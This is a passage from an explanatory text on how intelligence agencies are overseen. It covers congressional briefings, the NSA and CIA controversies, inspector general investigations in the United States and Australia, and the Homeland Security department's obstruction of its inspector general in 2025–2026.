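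It is also doubtful that the law allowed a restricted briefing here. The statutory exception covers covert action, which is defined to exclude activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, and wiretapping fits that description. Representative Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, made this point to Bush in a letter of January 4, 2006, quoted in beSpacific's *Limited Congressional Briefings on NSA Spying “Inconsistent With the Law” Says CRS*. Two weeks later a memorandum for Congress, Cumming (2006), *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence*, took up her question and concluded, in a passage that the Federation of American Scientists quotes, that limiting notice to the eight leaders "would appear to be inconsistent with the law." Some Republican leaders resented the memorandum, but Mike DeWine, a Republican on the Senate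 committee, read the statute the same way. The administration's best argument relied on a different clause, under which officials are to show "due regard" for protecting sources and methods. Kitrosser (2007), in *“Macro-Transparency” as Structural Directive*, lists this as only a possible basis for telling fewer people.

Even briefed members did not necessarily know everything. According to HuffPost's *Bush's Secret Spy Programs*, Harman told the Associated Press that she had once asked Alberto Gonzales, by then Attorney General, whether the government was running any other undisclosed intelligence activities. "He looked me in the eye and said 'no,'" she recalled. But the same presidential orders had authorized other activities, whose details were still classified in 2009. Hayden insisted that the top members had been well informed throughout.

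### Bulk telephone records

Restricted briefings cannot explain the next failure, because the whole committee knew what the NSA was doing. From 2006 the agency collected in bulk the numbers, times and durations of Americans' telephone calls, but not the conversations. It relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had secretly accepted that nearly everyone's call records were relevant, because the NSA might need to search all of them to find a few suspicious ones.

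The executive branch also wrote a classified description of the program for all members of Congress to read before they voted on renewing the law. Senators could read it in a secure room, but in 2011 the House intelligence committee did not share the new version with the rest of the House, so representatives first elected in 2010 could vote without having seen it. Offering to brief every member achieves little if a committee can quietly fail to pass the briefing on, and busy legislators who do visit the reading room have to know what to look for.

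Ron Wyden of Oregon and Mark Udall of Colorado, two Democrats on the Senate committee, thought the court's interpretation went far beyond what the public would find in the statute. They could not reveal the interpretation, so they warned that it existed. On May 26, 2011, Wyden told the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how their government had secretly interpreted the law. The Senate voted to renew the law the same day. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "not wittingly." Wyden, whose staff had sent the question in advance, knew the answer was wrong but could not correct it in public. In June, Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave reporters one of the court's orders.

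The two senators had raised an alarm but could not say what it was about, and most listeners had little reason to act on it. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, and most of its members had access to the same files and considered the program lawful and useful. A citizen who heard both sides could not tell whether Wyden and Udall had found an abuse or merely held a stricter view of privacy. Events later supported them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in January 2014 that it knew of no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 had never authorized the program, and Congress ended the bulk collection a few weeks later.

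Kitrosser drew a distinction for the wiretapping case that fits this one even better. She argues that the Constitution allows officials to carry out a law in secret as long as the law itself is public, an arrangement she calls macro-transparency with micro-secrecy. Few people would have objected to keeping the names of the NSA's targets secret, but publishing the interpretation of Section 215 would have let the rest of Congress debate whether it wanted such a law. Officials could answer that the interpretation revealed the method. That is partly true, but terrorists already had good reason to assume that the NSA was interested in their phone calls.

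### The Senate's study of CIA interrogation

After the 2001 attacks, the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons and interrogated some of them with methods that included waterboarding. It told the Senate committee's two leaders about these methods in September 2002, after it had begun using them. The other members heard about them on September 6, 2006, hours before Bush announced the program publicly. In the meantime, Rockefeller had again written to Cheney, and the National Archives (2022) holds March 2005 emails from Cheney's office about receiving that letter. In *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller’s Service on the Senate Select Committee* (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014), Rockefeller's staff recalled that the disclosures about surveillance and interrogation dramatically undermined members' trust in the agencies, since most of the committee had known of neither program.

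The committee began to look closely only after another newspaper story, a December 2007 *New York Times* report that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The CIA offered its written cables as a substitute, and what the staff read in them persuaded members to vote 14 to 1 in March 2009 for a full study.

The staff went through more than six million pages. They worked in a building in Virginia the CIA had leased, on computers the CIA supplied, and CIA contractors read each document before the staff could see it. The study cost about $40 million, and Feinstein, who by then chaired the committee, blamed most of that on the CIA's demands. In December 2012 the committee voted 9 to 6 to approve the finished study, which runs to more than 6,700 pages.

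The staff never interviewed the officers involved. In August 2009 the Justice Department widened a criminal investigation into the interrogations, so CIA officers risked incriminating themselves by talking, and the Republicans soon withdrew from the study. The staff had to rely on cables, emails and transcripts of earlier interviews by the CIA's inspector general and others.

In January 2014 the CIA's director, John Brennan, told Feinstein that agency personnel had searched the part of the computer network set aside for the committee. They wanted to know how the staff had obtained a set of internal CIA documents, known as the Panetta Review, that in Feinstein's view agreed with the study's harshest findings. A CIA lawyer also reported the staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime. Feinstein raised the dispute on the Senate floor in March, and Brennan denied that the agency had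 hacked into the committee's computers. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, or caused others to, and that the criminal referral rested on inaccurate information. Brennan apologized. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody, and a review board that Brennan appointed recommended no punishment.

The committee published a summary of about 500 pages on December 9, 2014. It counted 119 detainees and found that the CIA had wrongly held at least 26 of them, even by the agency's own standards. It concluded that the harsh methods were not an effective way to get intelligence and that the CIA had repeatedly misinformed the White House, the Justice Department and Congress about those methods. In its reply, the CIA admitted that it had been unprepared and had made serious mistakes in running the prisons. It denied any systematic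 effort to deceive, and maintained that detainees subjected to the methods had provided valuable intelligence. The Republican minority argued that the majority had misread several counterterrorism cases and should not have judged people it had never interviewed.

The lack of interviews matters more for some findings than for others. Documents alone are weak evidence of what an officer believed or intended, so the minority had a fair objection to any suggestion of deliberate lying. But the staff could check without interviews whether the CIA had described its results accurately, by comparing the agency's statements to Congress with its own cables, and six million pages of documents are better evidence of that than a few dozen recollections.

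The study led Congress in 2015 to limit interrogators across the government to the methods in the Army's field manual. The study's full text is still classified. When Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2015, the new committee chairman, Richard Burr, asked the executive branch to return its copies.

### Why members put little into it

An investigation that takes years of reading cables is unusual in Congress. The political scientist Amy Zegart, in *Eyes on Spies* (2011), argues that most members neglect intelligence because they respond sensibly to their incentives. Voters seldom reward work they cannot see. Few organized groups watch the intelligence committees the way farmers watch the agriculture committees or veterans watch the veterans' affairs committees. A member who finds and fixes a problem in a secret program may never be able to mention it in a campaign.

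Expertise is scarce on intelligence committees because hardly any legislators have worked in intelligence, and they cannot study secret programs at home. By contrast, many know something about farming, banking or the armed forces before they join the committees on those subjects. Members of intelligence committees learn on the job, and some leave just as they become useful. Bullis (2026) reported in *House intelligence and national security hawks suffer major losses* that the House committee lost three members in the November 2026 elections alone.

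Zegart also blames the division of power over the budget. The intelligence committees authorize spending, but the appropriations committees provide the money, so an agency that dislikes the intelligence committees' answer can turn to the appropriators. This weakens the threat to cut off funds, which defenders of restricted briefings rely on heavily. In 2004, the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks proposed that Congress combine the two powers in one committee. The change would have taken some power from the appropriators, and Congress did not adopt it.

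Zegart's account explains why Congress usually neglects oversight better than it explains the occasional bursts of effort. The Church Committee and the interrogation study both followed newspaper revelations, which gave members a public reason to investigate. This fits Rahul Sagar's view that Congress cannot regulate secret activity on its own initiative, because it relies on the executive for information, but is good at investigating what leakers have already exposed. Manosevitz finds this view realistic in *Secrets and Leaks*, a review of Sagar's book for a CIA journal.

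### What the committees do well

The executive branch usually justifies restricted briefings by citing the risk of leaks, yet there is little evidence that the committees leak much. Sagar suspects members do leak, because the law leaves them so few other ways to act on what they learn, but Manosevitz notes that Sagar admits he has no proof. The interrogation study is an encouraging example, since its staff handled millions of pages of classified material for years and the worst quarrel over security concerned documents they had moved from a CIA building to a safe in the Senate.

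Committees can also correct a program without anyone outside hearing of it. In 2011, the year they warned about telephone records, Wyden and Udall pressed the agencies for evidence that a parallel program, which collected Americans' email records in bulk, had been useful. By their account the agencies could not provide any, and the program ended that year. Officials said they closed it for operational and resource reasons. The two explanations are compatible, since a program that produces nothing also wastes resources.

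The public learned of this episode only because of Snowden, and there may well be similar ones that nobody has disclosed. The known record is therefore probably unfair to the committees, because their failures tend to become scandals while their successes stay classified. But this is a poor reason to give them much credit, since undiscovered abuses stay classified too.

When the agencies and committees can be open, the results are more obvious. In 2002 the two intelligence committees held a joint inquiry into the September 11 attacks, with nine public and thirteen closed hearings. A separate staff reviewed almost 500,000 pages and conducted about 300 interviews, according to Adler and colleagues. The committees' recommendations included a single Director of National Intelligence, an office that Congress created two years later.

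### Party control and the next Congress

These powers belong largely to the majority, which may not want to use them. According to the Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (2026), the Republican-run Congress gave the intelligence agencies little scrutiny in the first two years of President Trump's second term, although the administration fired or forced out hundreds of officers in that time. At least two of them were analysts who had worked on an assessment that contradicted the White House's Venezuela policy.

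Parties now use access to briefings as a weapon. House Republicans scheduled a closed-door session with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, for December 1, 2026, and admitted only the Foreign Affairs Committee and a select committee on China. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang* that the Intelligence Committee had wanted to attend. Its senior Democrat, Jim Himes of Connecticut, argued that members who receive regular intelligence briefings were best placed to ask how Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China. He blamed the exclusion on Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chairman. Huang later met Himes separately, which annoyed Crawford, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Huang meets with top Democrat on House Intelligence Committee* (2026). The private meeting may well have been informative,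 but a transcript that the whole committee could read would have been better.

Democrats won both chambers in November, and Himes will chair the House committee from January 2027. He plans to investigate what he calls retaliatory firings, possible self-censorship by analysts, the administration's dealings with intelligence contractors, and covert activity abroad. *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) urges the new Congress to demand answers about what it calls an assault on the intelligence community. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, is also creating a select committee on AI, which will have to share the subject with several existing committees that may be reluctant to give up power.

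A change of majority will not remove every conflict of interest, because some members of both parties are committed to the programs they oversee. A warrantless surveillance program expired in June 2026. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), an article in a left-leaning magazine, reports that in November Democrats sympathetic to the agencies wanted to revive it through the annual defense bill, before a new majority that would probably reform it took office. These Democrats may believe that the program saves lives, and they have seen evidence that the magazine's readers have not, but voters cannot tell whether they are acting on that belief or deferring to the agencies.

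### Britain's committee

Party leaders in Congress choose the members of the American committees, and the committees employ their own staff. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has depended more heavily on the government in both respects. Parliament appoints its nine members, but only from people the Prime Minister has nominated. Ministers can refuse it sensitive information, and under the Justice and Security Act of 2013 it generally cannot examine an ongoing operation unless the government agrees. It therefore has no equivalent of the American right to advance notice of covert action, and mostly reviews events after they have happened.

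The British committee's inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees after 2001, like the Senate's, had to judge secret interrogations largely from documents. Theresa May's government would not let the committee question many of the officers involved, and the committee ended the inquiry early because it did not think it could do the job properly. It reported in 2018 that in 232 cases British personnel had continued to supply questions to foreign services after they knew or suspected that a detainee was being mistreated. It also used the report to tell the public that it had been obstructed, which was probably the most useful thing it could still do.

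The Prime Minister's power to clear reports also lets him delay them. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019. He did not clear it before the general election that December, and it appeared only in July 2020. That same month, the committee's nine members held a secret vote for chair. They rejected Johnson's preferred candidate, Chris Grayling, and elected another Conservative, Julian Lewis, with the votes of the opposition members. The vote gave the committee more independence than the appointment rules seemed to allow. Johnson's party expelled Lewis from its parliamentary group for several months, but he kept the chair.

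Staff and money have been harder to secure. In 2025 the committee's chair, the Labour peer Lord Beamish, complained publicly that its small staff could not keep up with agencies whose budgets had grown enormously. The staff also belonged to the Cabinet Office, whose own intelligence work the committee is supposed to oversee. Ministers had also not told the committee about a disastrous leak of data on Afghans who had applied to come to Britain, while a court injunction kept it out of the newspapers.

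## Carrying out an inspector general's investigation

Congressional committees have to rely largely on what an agency tells them, but an inspector general (IG) can check that account against the agency's files. How far readers should trust the findings depends on how the IG chose the subject, which records the staff read, whom they interviewed and how much they could publish.

Glenn Fine, then the Justice Department's inspector general, left an unusually full record of these steps in his review of national security letters. The FBI uses these letters to demand customer records from telephone companies, internet providers, banks and credit agencies without a judge's approval. The records can include whom a person called and when, but not what they said. Before 2001, the FBI needed specific facts suggesting the customer was a foreign power or its agent. The Patriot Act required only that the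 records be relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation, and let the heads of all 56 FBI field offices sign the letters. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007), the FBI made about 8,500 requests in 2000 and about 56,000 in 2004. The law made the companies keep the letters secret, so customers did not know about the demands and could not complain.

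### Choosing the subject and telling the agency

When Congress renewed the Patriot Act in early 2006, over the Bush administration's objections it ordered the IG to examine the letters and set a deadline of March 9, 2007. The order covered "any improper or illegal use" of the letters, which was broad enough to include practices Congress did not know about.

An IG may also start from a complaint, a newspaper story or a routine inspection. Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, describes a case that began with a routine inspection in War on the Rocks' *An Attack on Inspector General Signals Something Much Bigger* (2020). During the Vietnam War, the CIA's Operation Chaos opened files on thousands of Americans in a search for foreign agitators in the antiwar movement. During a periodic inspection of the agency's operations branch in 1972, field officers told the staff of the CIA's IG, William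 Broe, that they were worried about the program. Broe wrote to the agency's executive director, and a formal review followed. The White House budget office had already audited Chaos without stopping it. Broe had none of the legal independence that later IGs received, but his staff could talk frankly with officers across the agency.

An IG who picks only safe subjects can look busy for years. One way to detect this is to compare the office's list of reviews with the scandals exposed by other means. Check and Radsan (2010), in *One Lantern in the Darkest Night*, a study of the CIA's IG, conclude that journalists often got to the story first. Sinnar (2015), in *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive*, describes a civil rights office that struggled for influence under several administrations. Such an office may well drift toward uncontroversial work.

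The IG normally has to tell the agency about a review, because somebody must retrieve the files and arrange the interviews, and this notice changes the agency's behavior. Sinnar (2012), in *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight*, reports that one improper FBI practice fell sharply once people knew that Fine was investigating. The public benefited, but a sample of letters written after the notice would have made the FBI look better than it was. Fine's review covered 2003 to 2005, before Congress ordered it, so agents could no longer change what they had done. They could still have tidied the files, so an IG has reason not to announce which ones the staff will read.

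### Drawing the sample

The FBI made 143,074 requests in those three years, too many to check individually. Fine's staff visited four field offices (Chicago, New York, Philadelphia and San Francisco), chosen from the eight that had made the most requests. They selected 77 case files there and read up to five letters in each, 293 in all. Fine (2007) told Congress in *The FBI's Use of National Security Letters and Section 215 Requests* that some files filled the equivalent of 20 or 30 boxes.

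The staff found 22 possible violations that nobody had reported, in 17 of the 77 files. During the same three years, the whole FBI had reported only 26. They varied in seriousness. In one espionage case, agents had demanded full credit reports, which the law allowed only in terrorism cases. In other cases, a telephone company had sent more than the FBI asked for, and nobody at the FBI had noticed or reported it. Companies and other recipients of the FBI's requests caused 10 of the 22.

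The 22 violations amount to 7.5% of the letters in the sample. If that rate held for all of the roughly 44,000 letters the FBI issued in terrorism and espionage cases in this period, about 3,300 involved a possible violation, and the FBI reported fewer than 1% of those. But the staff chose the files by judgement rather than at random, to get a mix of open and closed cases and of early and full investigations. Such a sample can show that a problem exists and help explain it, but gives only a rough idea of how common it is. Fine said he had no reason to think the four offices were unusual, though the FBI could reasonably have objected that he had not shown they were typical.

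In 2007 the FBI's own inspectors examined the letters in a random 10% of field office case files and found at least 640 possible violations over four years, according to *The FBI's Use of National Security Letters and Section 215 Orders* (Fine, 2008). The rate was 9.43%, somewhat higher than the rate Fine had found. Agents had previously reported fewer than 2% of these violations to headquarters, so a field office's failure to report any was very weak evidence that it had committed none. When Fine's staff rechecked some of the files, they found violations that the FBI's inspectors had missed, so even 9.43% was probably too low.

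### Reading the files

A good way to test an agency's figures is to compare two sets of records that different people kept for different purposes. The FBI kept a database of its national security letters and used it to prepare classified reports for Congress. Fine's staff counted the letters in their 77 files and looked for them in the database. The files contained 17% more letters than the database, and 22% more requests. (One letter can contain several requests.)

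Requests went unreported for mundane reasons. Staff entered almost 4,600 of them too late for the report to Congress covering that period, and later reports left them out because each covered only six months. When a clerk left the number of requests blank, the database recorded zero, and errors like this kept another 477 requests out of the reports. In some cases the database also listed the person under investigation as non-American by default. A malfunction had destroyed an unknown amount of data. Fine's staff estimated that about 8,850 requests, or 6% of the total, were missing from the database.

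The committees that received these reports could not have discovered the undercount, since the figures looked plausible and the evidence that they were wrong was in boxes in field offices. Better briefings would not have helped, because the officials who gave them had the same wrong numbers.

The most serious discovery was that the FBI had obtained telephone records without a national security letter. Between March 2003 and December 2005, a unit at headquarters gave three telephone companies at least 739 "exigent letters", asking for records on about 3,000 telephone numbers. The letters said that there was an emergency, which was often untrue, and that the FBI had already submitted requests for subpoenas to a federal prosecutor. Fine's staff drew 88 of the letters at random and examined the FBI's supporting documents for the first 25. They could not confirm that a subpoena request had been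 submitted for any of the 25. None of the signers had authority to sign national security letters, and in many cases the unit obtained proper ones only months later, to cover records it already had.

Fine could not fully check whether the right people had signed the letters, because three of the four field offices had kept no signed copies and no FBI policy required them to. He reported the gap as a finding, and his first recommendation was that signed copies be kept. If an IG doesn't report missing records, the agency has a reason to lose more of them.

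### Interviewing

Files can show that somebody broke a rule, but investigators usually need interviews to learn why. Fine's staff interviewed more than 100 people. FBI lawyers said they had learned about the exigent letters in late 2004, and that one of them had immediately thought the practice was illegal. The lawyers advised the unit for nearly two years to limit and fix the practice, but it continued.

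The staff also learned why lawyers in the field offices had caught so few errors. These lawyers reported to the head of their office, and by the time a letter reached them, the office's supervisors had already approved the investigation. Some of the lawyers did not feel free to reject requests, even though reviewing them was their job. When one lawyer informally asked 22 colleagues whether they would approve a particular request, some said they would, for reasons unrelated to its merits.

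Fine concluded that agents had been careless, confused and badly trained, but that none had set out to break the law. This is convincing for most of the violations, since many involved mistyped numbers or confusion between two similar provisions on credit reports. It is a generous reading of the exigent letters, because the unit sent the same false statement about subpoenas hundreds of times and continued after the lawyers had objected. Fine left the question open and began a separate investigation into who was responsible, which he finished in January 2010.

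Interviews are weak evidence of whether a secret power is useful. Congress had also asked Fine whether the letters were useful, and agents told his staff that they were indispensable, or "our bread and butter." The FBI did not label information that came from the letters, so nobody could count how often it had led to a prosecution or an intelligence report. Fine could report the agents' opinion and some examples, but he could not test whether the opinion was right.

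Witnesses must also trust the interviewer. Check and Radsan retell a story from Floyd Paseman, a CIA officer who suspected his station chief of taking government furniture. Paseman told the CIA's IG in private, and his boss soon retaliated, because the IG and the boss were old friends. Congress had not yet made the IG's post independent. When Sinnar wrote in 2012, IGs still could not compel former officials to testify, so an official could avoid questions by resigning. She recommended that Congress give IGs this power.

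### Comments, classification and the two versions

Before publishing, an IG sends a draft to the agency, which can correct mistakes and write a reply. Fine printed the replies of the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and the FBI in an appendix, where readers could compare them with his findings. The FBI accepted all ten of his recommendations. An agency can also use this stage to delay the report or bargain over its wording. Outsiders will rarely see this happen, but a summary much milder than the chapters it covers would be one sign of bargaining.

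Officials then review the text for classified information. Fine prepared for this by keeping his executive summary of more than 40 pages completely unclassified. Congress received the full classified version, and the public a version with some passages blacked out. Fine told the House Judiciary Committee that the public version contained all his main findings and that the FBI had agreed to declassify important parts of it.

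His successors had a harder time. The third review of the letters, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2014), protests in its first footnote against the redactions. Some of them removed information that was identical or very similar to what the office had published in earlier reports. The FBI also removed legal advice from the copy that went to Congress. Publishing information a second time does not make it more dangerous, so redactions like these suggest that officials were protecting something other than security. The IG could not overrule the redactions but could tell readers that they were wrong. In 2016, after the *New York Times* sued for the 2007 report, the office released it again with some of the hidden passages restored.

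Reports can also come out too late to matter. The 2014 report dealt with letters from 2007 to 2009. In the summer of 2005, the CIA's IG finished a report on the agency's failures before the September 11 attacks, and the public saw only its executive summary, two years later.

### Following up the recommendations

IGs cannot order anyone to do anything. *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General*, a law review article, explains that their power comes mostly from publishing what they find, drawing criticism from Congress and the press, and referring cases to law enforcement. An agency that accepts every recommendation and then does little can therefore outlast the bad publicity unless the IG comes back to check.

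Congress had required Fine to follow up after a year. In the meantime the FBI had ordered an inspection and promised tighter controls. By 2008 it had banned exigent letters, trained its agents and set up a compliance office, but had not yet dealt with the field lawyers' reluctance to challenge their superiors. By 2014 the FBI and the Justice Department had carried out 31 of the 41 recommendations from three earlier reports, and compliance had improved substantially. The IG's staff gave most of the credit to new software, which offered agents drop-down menus, filled in some fields automatically and helped ensure that each letter went through legal review.

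At the same time, the number of violations that agents reported rose from 26 in 2003–2005 to 84 in 2006 alone and 398 in 2008–2009. Much of the increase probably came from agents who now recognized violations and knew that somebody might look for them, so the figures alone don't show that the FBI was getting worse. After an alarm, a rise in reported violations can be a good sign, and a sudden fall would be more worrying.

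A count of completed recommendations can also mislead, because easy and hard ones count equally. In 2007 Fine advised the Justice Department to consider asking Congress to define "toll billing records", a phrase in the law that determined which telephone data the FBI could demand. Seven years later Congress still had not defined it, and the IG was urging the department to try again.

During the 2014 review, the FBI refused to show the IG's staff 12 credit reports when they arrived in San Francisco. It gave way only on the last day, after the Deputy Attorney General stepped in. Since then, IGs have faced much more serious obstruction, and some have been dismissed. Pasternak's *Undoing Accountability* reports that the Homeland Security IG wrote to congressional committees in 2026 to warn them about the department's conduct.

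### Carter Page and the other surveillance applications

The FBI must persuade the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that a target is probably an agent of a foreign power before the court will approve a wiretap. The judges hear only the government's side, and the target almost never gets to challenge the application afterwards. In 2000 the court complained of errors in 75 applications. The FBI responded with the Woods Procedures, which require an agent to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual statement in an application.

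In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's IG, reported on four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. He identified 17 significant errors or omissions, according to WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI's FISA Applications*. The FBI relied on reports from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, and overstated his record as a source. The Woods Procedures required the FBI to show its description of Steele to the agent who dealt with him, but nobody did, and the agent said he would not have approved it. The FBI also kept relying on Steele after the main source for his reports had contradicted him.

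Because Page's case was politically charged, the errors could have meant either that the FBI had treated him unfairly or that it was careless with everybody. To find out, Horowitz's staff examined 29 other applications, out of 3,399 that concerned Americans or other "U.S. persons" over five years. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports that four of the 29 Woods files were missing. In each of the other 25 applications, the staff found statements that the file contradicted or did not support, with an average of about 20 per application and about 65 in the worst. The Justice Department then reviewed all 29 applications and told the court about 209 errors, four of which it considered material. Another 209 statements lacked proper support in the files, though the FBI later found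 it elsewhere. A wider search showed that at least 183 of more than 7,000 files were missing or incomplete.

The staff had chosen the 29 applications by judgement, as Fine's staff had. If the sample had been random, finding a problem in every application would have let the auditors say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of all applications had one. Even without that calculation, problems in all 29 applications, across eight field offices, are hard to explain as bad luck.

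How much the errors mattered is less clear. A commentator for Lawfare, a website on national security law, argued that most were technical, that none had affected a ruling, and that Horowitz had written his summary in a way that invited alarming headlines. Many of the errors were small, such as giving November 2015 as the date of a records review that took place in July. But one of the four material errors was to report that a target had expressed support for an organization without adding that the target had said so to provoke the police. The Justice Department, which had submitted the applications, judged that none of the errors undermined the court's decisions, and Horowitz did not assess this himself.

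A more important limit was that the audit tested whether documents in the file supported the statements in an application, and did not look for facts the FBI had left out. Omissions were among the worst failures in Page's case, and an agent could leave out everything in a target's favor and still have a perfect Woods file. The audit therefore shows that carelessness was widespread, but it cannot show whether other targets were treated as Page was. In May 2020 the Justice Department's National Security Division began checking a sample of applications for omissions. It also planned to stop warning field offices which applications it would review for accuracy.

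Horowitz published his first findings in a short memorandum on March 30, 2020, almost eighteen months before he completed the audit. Four days later the court ordered the government to account for the errors in all 29 applications. Few IGs have their findings read by a body that can deny the agency's requests and has reason to feel misled.

### The CIA's interrogations

In 2004, long before the Senate committee began its study, the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, reported on the agency's interrogations of terrorism suspects. He found that officers had gone beyond even the permissive advice of the Justice Department's lawyers. The CIA had told those lawyers that it would not repeat waterboarding to any substantial degree, but officers waterboarded one detainee 183 times. Sinnar writes that Helgerson's findings reportedly contributed to the lawyers' decision to temporarily withdraw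 their approval of harsh methods. The lawyers' office later approved harsh interrogations again under new leadership.

The public could not read any of this until 2009, when the Obama administration released a redacted version. Eric Holder, the Attorney General, said reading the report had helped persuade him to reopen criminal investigations. The review was thorough and influenced the few officials who could see it, but for five years those officials could also reverse their decisions without having to explain why to anyone outside.

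Helgerson's office continued to investigate the treatment of detainees. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, ordered an inquiry into the office itself, which led to an ombudsman to hear complaints against the IG and a new "quality control" officer within the office. The head of an agency under investigation was examining the investigator, and Sinnar treats the episode as a prominent case of interference with an IG's independence. IGs do make mistakes, and the officers they investigate deserve somewhere to complain, but those complaints are better handled by someone the IG is not investigating.

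### Australia's inquiry into killings in Afghanistan

The Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force, who works outside the military chain of command, began an inquiry in 2016 into rumors that Australian special forces had committed war crimes in Afghanistan. Paul Brereton, a judge and Army Reserve major general, led the inquiry and interviewed 423 witnesses. In his report, published with redactions in November 2020, he found credible information that Australian soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people and that 25 current or former members of the forces had taken part.

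A review that relied on files would have missed most of this, because the soldiers had falsified the files. Brereton found that some of them had placed weapons or radios beside bodies and photographed them to make the dead look like legitimate targets, and that official reports had repeated the story. Fine could trust the FBI case files because the agents who wrote them mostly did not know they were doing anything wrong. When people know they have committed a crime, the IG also has to investigate the records they leave behind.

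The law let Brereton compel witnesses to answer even if they incriminated themselves, but prosecutors could not use those answers against them. The Senate's staff had no such arrangement and never interviewed the CIA's interrogators. The Australian method probably established the truth faster than a criminal investigation would have, but it slowed the prosecutions that followed. A new Office of the Special Investigator had to build its cases without the compelled answers, and police did not charge anyone with murder until March 2023. Brereton also recommended that Australia compensate the victims' families without waiting for convictions, but the government did not set up a compensation scheme until 2024.

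### What inspectors general achieve

In *Protecting Rights from Within?*, Sinnar compared five American reviews from the years after the September 11 attacks. They covered the national security letters, the CIA's interrogations, the detention of hundreds of immigrants, the transfer of a Canadian citizen to Syria and the military's monitoring of protests. Sinnar emphasizes that the reviews differed greatly in independence and rigor. The best revealed violations that no court would have heard about. For instance, nobody could have sued over the exigent letters, because nobody outside knew they existed.

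IGs did much less for the victims. Most received no remedy, and even the strongest reviews had no serious consequences for senior officials. A partial exception was a 2003 report in which the Justice Department's IG sharply criticized the detention of the immigrants, although government lawyers considered it lawful and the courts had not yet decided. The report helped some former detainees win a settlement. An IG can therefore condemn conduct as unfair even where the law is unclear, which a court usually cannot do.

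But the IGs in Sinnar's study avoided constitutional questions and measured conduct mainly against statutes, regulations and internal guidelines. This works badly if the rule itself, or the government's reading of it, is the problem. In April 2008 Fine told Congress that his office had found no illegal use of Section 215 orders in 2006, the year the bulk collection of telephone records began under that section. An IG would have needed unusual confidence to declare that the judges who approved the collection had misread the statute, and a federal appeals court did not reject their reading until 2015. Fine's finding was good evidence that the FBI had stayed within its orders, but hardly any evidence that they were lawful.

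The review of national security letters probably had so much effect because Fine had an order from Congress, full access to the files and a public version that contained his main findings. The order seems to matter least, since Horowitz started his audit himself and still got results. But an order does help protect an IG who takes on an unwelcome subject, and Fine's guaranteed that he would return to the letters. The CIA review shows what an IG loses without a public version. These cases cannot prove which condition was decisive, because they are few and famous, and reviews that changed nothing are much harder to find.

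Sinnar advises against Congress letting IGs enforce their recommendations. She thinks IGs can criticize agencies so freely partly because they cannot compel them to act. An IG who could stop a surveillance program would have to answer for the next attack, and might become as cautious as the officials who run the program.

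## Protecting overseers' access and tenure

An agency that dislikes an overseer's findings can dispute them, withhold the records, limit who may read the report, cancel the inquiry or have the overseer dismissed. Officials have a legal defense for each of these last four actions.

The Department of Homeland Security runs border control, immigration enforcement, airport screening and the Secret Service. In 2025 and 2026 it withheld records from its own inspector general, kept one of his findings from almost everyone, and hinted that it might cancel some of his inquiries. Meanwhile, President Trump dismissed the inspectors general of many other departments.

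### Withholding records

On March 2, 2026, Joseph Cuffari, the department's IG, wrote to the leaders of three congressional committees that the department had "systematically obstructed" his work. His letter lists eleven refusals, nine involving databases and two involving compartments. Senator Gary Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on one of those committees, attached it to a letter of his own.

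Cuffari's staff had used the main enforcement database of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for about ten years. In November 2025 ICE cut them off at the request of Customs and Border Protection, another part of the department. The department had already ended their standing access to a database of employees and contractors eligible to see classified information. Investigators now had to ask case by case, which risked revealing whom they were investigating.

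In some cases the department offered data extracts instead of direct access. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sent extracts from Secure Flight, its system for screening airline passengers, but the IG's staff could not validate them. An extract is much weaker evidence than the database because the agency chooses what to include, and an auditor cannot find records it left out. Glenn Fine's staff could not have caught the FBI's undercount from an extract.

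The refusal that Cuffari considered most serious affected a criminal investigation with national security implications, which another law enforcement agency had asked his office to join. On April 3, 2025, he requested access to a counterintelligence database run by the department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis. In July the department agreed to grant access if the Director of National Intelligence authorized it. Cuffari obtained that authorization in September, but the office still refused. The department's conditions would have required him to describe the investigation to people who might be connected to its subjects.

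The same office, the Office of Intelligence and Analysis, also blocked his access to two compartments belonging to intelligence agencies outside the department. Those agencies had approved the IG's requests, but the office refused to carry out the remaining formality, called indoctrination, which it normally does for the department's staff. One refusal kept out Cuffari himself and delayed a review of how the Secret Service handles intelligence about threats, which he had begun after the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024.

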